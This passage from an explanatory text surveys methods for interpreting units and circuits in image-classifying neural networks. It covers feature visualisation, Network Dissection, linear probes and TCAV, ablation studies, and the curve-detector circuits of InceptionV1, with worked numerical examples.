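5. Repeat for a few hundred steps, or until the value stops rising.

This is the same calculus as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

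The best image is easy to work out for a unit connected directly to the pixels. Let s(x) = w·x, the weighted sum of the pixels, and let R(x) be half the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of s(x) − λR(x) is w − λx, which is zero when x = w/λ. So the best image is the unit's own weight picture, made brighter or dimmer. A sigmoid changes only the brightness, so Burrell's grey blobs were already feature visualisations.

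There is no such formula for deeper units, and the regulariser matters a great deal. Without one, gradient ascent tends to produce an image like television static, which activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognisable. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert reviewed the remedies in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One remedy penalises fine-grained noise. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They argued that synthetic images help separate what a unit responds to from what merely accompanies it. For example, the photographs that most activated one unit showed baseballs, but its synthetic image suggested stripes.

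A third remedy is to search only among images that look fairly natural. Gale and colleagues did this with an image generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They ran 200 steps of gradient ascent on those numbers instead of on the pixels. Even so, fewer than 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers they tested gave pictures in which people consistently saw an object.

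Output units can be used to check the procedure because their correct labels are known. In a demonstration, *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox for comparing neural networks with brains, synthesised images for AlexNet's ostrich, peacock and flamingo units, and each image showed the right bird. This is only weak evidence that images synthesised for hidden units can be trusted, because hidden units have no such labels.

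In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared how a network processes synthetic images and photographs that activate the same output unit. Through much of the network, the activations for a synthetic image were no more like those for photographs of the same class than like those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became similar to those for same-class photographs only in the later layers. Because the synthetic image produces a high activation through different processing, its appearance may be a poor guide to how photographs activate the unit. The researchers also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. An auditor who does not trust the network's supplier therefore cannot rely on the visualisations alone.

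Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace some of these problems to searching for the image with the highest possible score, which is an extreme case and may resemble nothing in the natural world. If researchers instead collect photographs that score above a cut-off, and strong activations are rare, most of the selected photographs are only just above the cut-off, and a small change to it can replace many of them.

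Their alternative is to look for a whole distribution of images, q, whose average activation reaches a chosen level while q stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. If closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βs(x))

where β controls how strongly q favours high activations. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0 and 10 per cent give an activation of 1. With β = 2.2, e^β is about 9, so the second group becomes nine times as heavy and the two groups are equally common in q. Images with low activations become rarer but are not excluded.

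Zhou and colleagues sample from q with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image, calculate which changes would raise the activation, and nudge the image that way. They tested the method on 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, one of the general models that Colin and colleagues studied. These features were entries in a learned dictionary rather than single units. At similar activation levels, the new images scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for an established optimisation method and 0.33 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text. On another quality measure, the new method and the text-based method scored almost the same.

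These scores show that the pictures look better, but not that they accurately depict what the features respond to. If a feature responds to a wing-like curve, a diffusion model may well draw a plausible bird around it, even though the curve alone would activate the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

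### Matching units with labelled concepts

However faithful a picture is, a person still has to put it into words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. The method has four steps:

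1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activation exceeds the threshold. The marked area is the unit's mask.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the mask and the labelled area by the number that are in at least one of them, with both numbers totalled over all the relevant images. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
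4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

For example, suppose a mask covers 200 pixels, the label "dog" covers 300, and they overlap in 100. The union contains 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Half of the mask is on the dog, and a third of the dog is inside the mask.

The cut-off is far lower than that. With the same mask and label, an overlap of 20 pixels scores 20/480, or about 0.042, which is just enough. A unit can therefore count as a dog detector when 90 per cent of its mask is off the dog and it misses 93 per cent of the dog. This is still much better than chance: if a mask and a label each covered 0.5 per cent of all pixels and were placed independently, their expected IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The score also penalises large concepts. A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the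 pixels cannot score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10 per cent of them, such as sky, even if the whole mask is on the sky. Published examples score well above the cut-off but are far from perfect. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show units from a much deeper network, ResNet-152, with scores from about 0.09 to 0.29.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe one such unit in detail. It is in the last of the 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The unit matched airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, even though "airplane" was not one of the training labels. Five of the scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar", did have to do with aviation. When they used the unit to pick out airliners and warplanes in ImageNet, its balanced accuracy (the average of its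 success rates on aircraft and on everything else) was 85.6 per cent.

This result can be reconciled with the butterfly study because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are aircraft. If the unit correctly classified 85.6 per cent of images with aircraft and 85.6 per cent of those without, about 99 of every 100 images above its threshold in the full collection would show something other than aircraft. Bau and colleagues emphasise that the unit separates aircraft from other objects far better than chance, whereas Gale and colleagues emphasise that most images that activate such a unit don't show the object it is supposed to detect.

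### The share of matched units in each layer

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by asking online raters about units in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They took the units for which raters had confirmed a human-written description and asked whether the automatic label also described most of each unit's top image patches.

| Layer | Units | Units that raters could interpret | Share of those units with an accepted automatic label |
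|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 71% |

Multiplying the last two percentages in each row gives the approximate share of all units that have an acceptable automatic label. This share rises from 22 per cent in the first layer to 54 per cent in the fifth. Some of the rise is due to the vocabulary, because Broden has hundreds of names for objects but few for the simple patterns found in early layers.

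*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks these counts down by type of concept. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 interpretable units responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the fifth, 114 of the 194 responded to objects. So the network moves from simple properties towards objects, as the textbook account predicts. The middle layers fit that account much less well. The third layer already had 109 object units but only 13 part units, and no layer had more than 17 part units. If the network assembled objects from nameable parts, one would expect many part units before the object units appear.

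VGG-16 fits the textbook account slightly better. Its units matched the most kinds of object in the last convolutional layer and the most kinds of part two layers earlier, though the difference for parts was small, at 25 kinds against 22 in the last layer. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in AlexNet's fifth layer progressed from simple to complex detectors during training, by responding to textures or materials before objects. Two units did respond to roads before they responded to cars and airplanes, which suggests that a unit can first respond to an object's usual surroundings rather than to its parts.

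Even if the units matched the textbook account perfectly, that would not show that the network builds later features from earlier ones, because the car units in one layer might not depend on the wheel units in the layer before.

### Rotating the axes

In the earlier example of the bar and the loop, the mixed units p and q did the same job as two units that people could understand. Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that single units throughout large networks are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units in the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, which replaced them with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the distances between images. If f(x) is the list of original activations and Q is the rotation, the new list is Qf(x). The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network gives the same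 answers as before.

The rotated units matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original ones, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without rotation, so a network can lose most of its units that match concepts and still be nearly as accurate.

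The drop shows that single units are more legible than random directions. This is probably because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which can lead training to treat the units' axes differently from other directions. But the test does not show that single units are the most legible directions, because it compares them only with random blends of all 256 units, which no one would expect to be particularly legible. One of the blends also shows again that top images can mislead. Its top patches consistently showed heads, but over the whole collection it matched heads less well than the best single unit did. If Szegedy and colleagues relied on top images of this kind, they could easily have missed the difference that Bau and colleagues measured.

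Training conditions also affect legibility. Batch normalisation, a common procedure that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts but raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Three networks trained from different random starts had similar numbers of matched concepts, so the new pictures for individual units in Burrell's second training run do not mean that the layer as a whole has become more or less legible.

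### Problems with the labels

A unit can respond to an ordinary concept and still score badly because Broden doesn't include that concept. It can also receive a related but wrong name. Raters described one AlexNet unit as detecting windows, but the method labelled it "chequered". Another responded to horizontal lines and was labelled "crosswalk". Colin and colleagues criticise the method's fixed vocabulary, its restriction to single units, and its assumption that a unit is interpretable whenever it matches a concept. A single name is also incomplete for a polysemantic unit, such as one in GoogLeNet that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

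Gale and colleagues tested the labels more directly. In each of three networks, they picked the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" and measured its activations on ImageNet photographs. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units reached the 75 per cent standard for top images, and one had no buses among its top 60. The test is a little harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a photograph labelled as something else counts as a mistake even if there is a bus in the background. Still, the results show that a good IoU match is not enough to say that a unit detects buses.

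These scores don't measure whether the classifier uses a matched unit, so Bau and colleagues also removed units in their 2020 study. A network trained to add colour to greyscale images provides some indirect evidence that units reflect the task. It contained almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour to detect.

### Directions that detect a concept

If a concept is spread over several units, researchers can look for it directly with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The network's weights stay fixed. For each image, the investigator records the layer's activations as a list h and trains the probe to predict whether the concept is present:

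probability of the concept = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w define a direction. In the bar-and-loop example, a probe could learn the direction 2p − q and so find the bar.

Probes are so flexible that a good fit can be meaningless. If a layer has 4,096 units and the investigator has 100 images, there is almost always a direction that separates the images into any two groups, even random ones. The investigator therefore has to test the probe on new images. Even then, a probe for "boat" may have learned to recognise water, which appears in both the old and the new photographs of boats. And a probe that does detect boats doesn't show that the network ever combines its units in the same way.

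Been Kim and colleagues tried to close this gap with testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To ask whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", they collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes for an image x is then

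S(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations in the layer, g is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and ∇g is the gradient, which lists how much the score would change with a small increase in each activation. S(x) is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

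Any set of images produces some direction, and the zebra score will usually rise or fall along it. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure many times with different random images and discard a concept unless its TCAV scores consistently differ from 0.5. Investigators also compare a concept's scores with those of random sets of images, because a score of 0.9 for stripes is unremarkable if a random set also gets 0.9.

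TCAV comes closer than a probe to testing whether the network uses a concept, because it measures how the network's output would change. But the direction that best separates images with a concept from images without it may not be the direction in which adding the concept moves the activations. The bar-and-loop network, whose score is 3p − q, is an example. Images without a loop have q = 0 or 1, and images with a loop have q = 2 or 3. The widest-margin boundary between the two groups is q = 1.5, so the concept activation vector for "loop" points along q. Raising q alone by 1 lowers the score by 1, so S(x) is −1 for every image and the TCAV score is 0. Yet adding a loop always raises the score by 1, because it raises p by 1 and q by 2. Repeating the test with random concepts would not necessarily expose the error, because the wrong answer is consistent.

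Frederik Pahde and colleagues identified this problem in real networks in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) and proposed estimating how the activations change with the concept. In the example, the average activations are (0.5, 0.5) without a loop and (1.5, 2.5) with one. Adding the difference, (1, 2), to the activations raises the score by 3 − 2 = 1, which is the correct amount. The method works here because bars are equally common with and without loops. In ordinary photographs, the difference would also include the effects of whatever tends to accompany the concept.

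### Naming units automatically

Probes and TCAV need a separate set of example images for every concept, and Network Dissection needs labelled pixels. Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng removed both requirements in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a matching caption. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each image in an unlabelled set. It then labels a unit with the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activations. Adding a concept only requires adding a word to the list. But the list is still fixed in advance, and the label depends on CLIP's associations as well as on the unit. If CLIP gives "bus" a high score for pictures of busy roads, a unit that responds to roads may be labelled "bus".

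*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, presents MAIA, a system that describes units without using a word list. A language model that can also process images looks at a unit's top images and proposes a description. It then generates or edits images to test the description, runs the unit on them and revises its proposal. This improves on looking only at top images, because a system that proposes "butterfly" can test whether the unit responds to butterflies and ignores flowers. However, a wrong description will go uncorrected if the model doesn't choose a test that would expose the error. In 2025, members of the same group extended the approach with an agent that checks its conclusions against new images and starts again if they fail.

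Other recent systems, such as DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate a feature, which yields both a description and a set of pictures. Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that a prompt can only lead to images that text can describe, and that many internal features may have no verbal equivalent. In one test, they generated pictures that activated the same feature to almost the same degree, between 16.1 and 17.7, while increasing the pictures' fit to a fixed text prompt from about 4 to 41. The content of the pictures changed greatly even though the activation barely did, so a system that also rewards agreement with text can end up illustrating the text rather than the feature.

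Most of these systems start from a unit's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) that these activations account for only a small percentage of a unit's effect on the network's output. They therefore describe each unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. A unit labelled "butterfly" on the basis of 60 photographs may still have most of its effect on images without butterflies.

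## Removing units and tracing connections

Top images, IoU scores and probes can't show whether a network uses a feature or how it builds that feature from earlier ones. To find out, an experimenter has to change an activation and see what changes later in the network, or read the weights that connect one layer to the next. Reading the weights only helps if the experimenter already has a fair idea of what the units at both ends respond to.

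### Ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a trained network. The basic procedure is short:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on new images, separately for each class.
2. Force one unit to output zero for every image. For a channel, this means its whole grid. Leave everything else alone and do not retrain.
3. Measure the accuracy again.
4. Repeat the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen units, since removing anything at all may do some damage.

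Setting a unit's output to zero is not an obviously neutral way to remove it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their average activation harmed performance more than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that ReLU units already output zero for many images, so the next layer was trained on inputs that often included zeros.

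The bar-and-loop network, which computes its score as 3p − q, shows how ablation can mislead. Setting p to zero changes the score for a bar alone from 2 to −1, and the score for a loop alone from 1 to −2. This shows that the network uses p, but it doesn't reveal a subtask, because p responds to both shapes. To remove only the loop, an experimenter would have to know the right direction and change both units together so that each equals a, which leaves a score of 2a.

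Finding no effect from removing a unit can also be misleading. Suppose two units both detect loops and the next layer takes the larger of their activations. Removing just one of them changes nothing, even though the network depends completely on detecting loops.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond mostly to one class are the ones a network's performance depends on. They studied a digit network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated the selectivity index that Gale and colleagues later criticised, taking μ₁ as its highest average activation for any class. They then removed the unit and recorded the change in loss over all test images.

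A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it caused. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing the others.

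Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels as units were removed. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on single units therefore seemed to be a sign of memorisation. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that detects curved edges might respond equally to all ten classes and so score close to zero on their index.

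### Damage to particular classes

Removing one unit can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from AlexNet and a newer network, and measured the effect on each class. One unit in the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, those two losses together lower the average by about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part.

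Some of this effect comes from selection. Zhou and colleagues reported the worst-hit class for every unit, and with 365 classes and 200 test images in each, one class is likely to look badly hurt by chance. Their control deals with much of this problem. When they rotated the layer's axes, as in the earlier test of legibility, and removed random directions instead of units, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy.

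They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal would most reduce performance on a given class. Performance on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of units at random made a negligible difference.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a cleaner design on the VGG-16 scene classifier described earlier. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by their importance to a class on the training images, and measured the damage on separate images. Their measure was balanced accuracy at telling the class from all the others, for which guessing gives 50 per cent. The results for "ski resort" were:

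| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts, and an accuracy of 53.5 per cent means it recognises about 7 per cent. The other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

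The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is the best evidence so far that a classifier divides its task into subtasks a person would recognise. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance and looked up the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the network uses these units, although the label "snow" depends on the matching procedure, which has a generous cut-off. Removing the "snow" unit would have the same effect even if it responded to any smooth white area. However, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none.

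### Whether the results conflict

Zhou and colleagues argued that the two sets of findings are compatible, and for large networks they are right. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that a unit's selectivity did not predict well how much removing it lowered overall accuracy. But selectivity did predict well how much accuracy fell for the worst-affected class, which Morcos and colleagues had not measured.

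This explanation works less well for the smaller networks. With ten classes, a 23-point loss in one of them lowers the average by 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Redundancy probably explains part of the difference. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, notes that a follow-up study agreed with Morcos and colleagues when it removed units one at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many together. It also cites Ukita, who found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation did more damage than removing units with a weak preference. Orientation is a property of edges rather than a class, so this fits the suspicion that class selectivity was the wrong thing to measure.

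Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn such units. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, it removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity during training. They could make networks much less selective with little or no loss of accuracy, but increasing selectivity reduced accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. So even if a network depends on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, it might have learned to recognise them without one.

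### How InceptionV1 builds a curve detector

Ablation can show that a later feature depends on an earlier one, but not how the network combines its inputs. To find out how, researchers at OpenAI read the weights of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the circuits project, in which a circuit is a set of features and the weights that join them.

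The best-studied circuit ends in ten units in a layer called 3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The network builds them in stages:

1. Units in the first layer respond to small patches of parallel light and dark stripes. These are Gabor filters, which nearly every image network learns, and they work as simple edge detectors.
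2. The next layers combine Gabor filters into rough lines, and rough lines into cleaner lines and small curves.
3. A unit in 3b has a 5 by 5 grid of weights for each unit in the layer before it. For an earlier curve unit with the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form an arc. At each point on the arc, the 3b unit is checking for a short piece of curve that runs in the right direction.
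4. For earlier curve units with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the activation.

The rule is that a long curve is a row of short curves along an arc, with no opposing ones. This is composition in the full sense, close to what 3Blue1Brown hoped for. The same rule applies to all ten units, since their weights are roughly rotated copies of one another.

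The weight pictures are slightly idealised. InceptionV1 passes these signals through a small intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues multiplied together the weights into and out of that layer, which ignores one ReLU. They also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

### Testing the curve detectors

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units detect curves. Four concern what the units respond to: synthesised images, ImageNet photographs, drawings of curves, and photographs rotated step by step. The other three concern the circuit. The incoming weights form a rule for detecting curves, later units for circles and spirals use the output as expected, and a person can rebuild the detector by hand.

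In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the response tests in detail, mainly on one unit. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Almost all the strong activations came from patches he had labelled as curves.

The unit's match with curves was less clear at weak activations. The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the patches labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. Gale and colleagues would count this heavily against it. Cammarata and colleagues attributed some of this to labelling errors, because images of what had caused a weak activation often revealed a faint curve that the labeller had missed. They also weighted each case by its activation, reasoning that strong activations affect later layers more. By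 that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the unit's output, a smaller majority than the word "detector" suggests.

Drawn curves gave much clearer results. The best ones raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness hardly mattered. As the researchers rotated a photograph, the activation of one unit in the family fell and that of the next rose. But changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are fragile even on curves, which they seem to detect.

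The hand-built version is the most demanding test. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a new network from the rule alone. Olah's 2020 talk about the project, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the copy has around 50,000 parameters, which its maker set without looking at the originals. The artificial units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

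Someone with a plausible but wrong account of the weights could not have built this copy. However, the comparison used drawings, and Shah notes that the copy lacks the original's robustness to colour and texture. A harder test would replace the original units in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure how many photographs it still classified correctly. This would also test what the rule for curves leaves out, which the drawn curves do not.

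### Dog heads and cars

Deeper in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either orientation. The network learned this method even though it could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Olah also reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Olah gives no error rate or control in the talk, but this is the specific error we would expect from the circuit.

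The car circuit is closer to the textbook hierarchy. A unit in layer 4c receives input from units in 4b that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights for windows are positive near the top of its patch, and its weights for wheels are positive near the bottom. The positions make this a stronger finding than a list of parts would be, because the unit should respond less to wheels above windows, which anyone could check by turning a photograph of a car upside down.

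In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units, and that later layers can usually distinguish cars from dogs because the two rarely appear in the same patch of an image. Superposition also makes the weights much harder to interpret, because if two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

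### Whether different networks learn the same features

Olah and colleagues propose that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. If each network learned its own features instead, findings about a circuit would apply only to the network studied. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a 50-layer residual network. All four also had units for a less expected pattern, fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet.

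They describe this evidence as anecdotal. All the networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, and the shared examples come from early layers, where there may be few good alternatives. In later layers, matching activations would not show that the networks share features, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be active for nearly the same photographs. To establish a shared circuit, researchers would need to find the same features over several layers in several networks, and the same weights connecting those features.

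More systematic comparisons give mixed results. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several copies of AlexNet from different random starts and paired their units by correlation. Some units had a close match in every network, while others had none, even where small groups of units seemed to represent the same features collectively. Zhou and colleagues found indirect evidence in five AlexNets with different starts. They trained a simple classifier on units from three of the networks to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, using only how well the unit matched each concept. On units from the other two networks, it picked the right class out of 365 in 38.67 per cent of cases. The link between a concept and its role therefore carries over at least partly from one network to another.

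Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that large models are converging on similar representations. They measured whether images that are close neighbours in one network's representation are also close neighbours in another's, which doesn't show whether the networks share units that people can understand. A rotated copy of a layer would match the original perfectly on this measure, although far fewer of its units would match concepts.

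### Searching for separate subtasks

The circuit researchers began with features and worked out what they did. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a method that begins with a subtask and searches for the part of the network that performs it. They trained a network in the usual way and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the rest, so that the remaining weights performed one subtask. A penalty on the number of weights kept made the mask discard weights the subtask didn't need.

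Researchers looked for two signs of modular design: different weights for different functions, and the same weights wherever a function recurs. The networks often specialised but largely failed to reuse weights. In one experiment, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice, but the network mostly used different weights for each pair.

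When masks were trained on an image classifier's weights using CIFAR-10 with one class left out, the masked network lost far more accuracy on that class than on most of the others. This means that many weights served only one class. Some of this is unavoidable, because each class has its own output unit. But a network that recognized all its classes from shared features such as wheels, wings and legs should have relatively few such weights.

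Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick reached a more favourable conclusion in *Break It Down* (2023). They define structural compositionality as solving a task by dividing it into subroutines, with a separate part of the network for each. In their vision tasks, a network saw four pictures of simple shapes and had to choose the odd one out. The rule for choosing combined two conditions, such as one shape lying inside another and two shapes touching.

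After training, Lepori and colleagues searched for a mask that selected weights able to handle one condition but not the other, then deleted those weights from the full network. A network with separate subroutines should then fail on that condition and still handle the other. Residual networks and vision transformers often did this, though not in every case. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Csordás and colleagues also found specialised weights, and Lepori and colleagues did not require a network to use one routine in two places.

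A serious weakness of masks is that the search may construct a solution instead of finding one. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues reported in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020) that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork about as accurate on ImageNet as a smaller trained network, even though the random network had not learned to classify photographs. Deleting the found weights from the full network, as Lepori and colleagues did, gives better evidence because it tests whether the original network depended on them.

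Recent work on pruning has the same problem. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method that searches for the connections each category needs and scores the reduced circuit by how well it can replace the original output unit. The median circuit needed 5.0 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. With 13.3 per cent of them, the median score was 188 per cent of the full network's. The paper suggests this happens because the full network has to suppress competing categories. Whatever the reason, it is doubtful that a circuit that scores higher than the full network accurately describes what that network does.

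The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Andrade (2025) reports circuits with an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent, which kept 90.9 per cent of the unpruned network's score. Each circuit used roughly half the network, an arrangement Andrade calls "semi-modular". A circuit for a whole category such as "dog" is not itself a subtask, and it may or may not contain steps that people can understand.

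Some separation also comes from the layout the programmer chose. InceptionV1 divides each block of layers into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until the end of the block. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on work by Voss and colleagues (2021), reports that all 30 curve-related features at one stage were in one of the four branches. Random placement would almost never produce this grouping. Voss and colleagues suspect that when a branch starts to specialise, it makes later units more likely to specialise further. The curve branch also has the largest grid of weights, 5 by 5, which may simply suit long curves.

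### Tracing concepts between layers automatically

Reading weights by hand is slow, so recent methods trace the connections automatically. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from a single image and join units in successive layers of a 50-layer residual network when the later unit is sensitive enough to the earlier one. One image can yield 20 circuits, each meant to correspond to a concept in the image.

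Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use directions instead of single units because they expect most units to respond to several unrelated concepts. They collect 50,000 lists of activations per layer, each from one position in one image, and extract recurring directions by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned parts. To label a direction, they trace which pixels produced it. This matters most in vision transformers, where a token may carry information from distant parts of the image. They then draw a graph whose points are directions and whose arrows show how much a direction in one layer contributes to a direction in a later one.

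They compared several ways of calculating the arrows by adding and deleting concepts in the earlier layer, and integrated gradients came out as the most faithful. The formula is

contribution of c to d = (c − c₀) × average of ∂d/∂c

where c is the earlier concept's activation, d is the later one's and c₀ is a baseline, often zero. The average is over a straight path that takes the earlier layer from its baseline to its actual activations. In the bar-and-loop network, an image with a loop alone has p = 1 and q = 2. The contributions to the score are 3 from p and −2 from q, which correctly add up to 1 but mean nothing to a person. Calculated for the bar and loop directions, they are 0 and 1. The arrows can only be as legible as the directions at their ends.

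Two features can also have identical arrows but combine their inputs differently. Let w = 1 if a photograph shows wheels and v = 1 if it shows windows, with each equal to 0 otherwise. One possible car feature requires both parts and equals w + v − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Another needs only one of them and equals w + v, but never more than 1. For a photograph with both parts, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign 0.5 to each part for either feature, so the graphs would be identical. A photograph with wheels alone distinguishes the two features, because it activates only the second.

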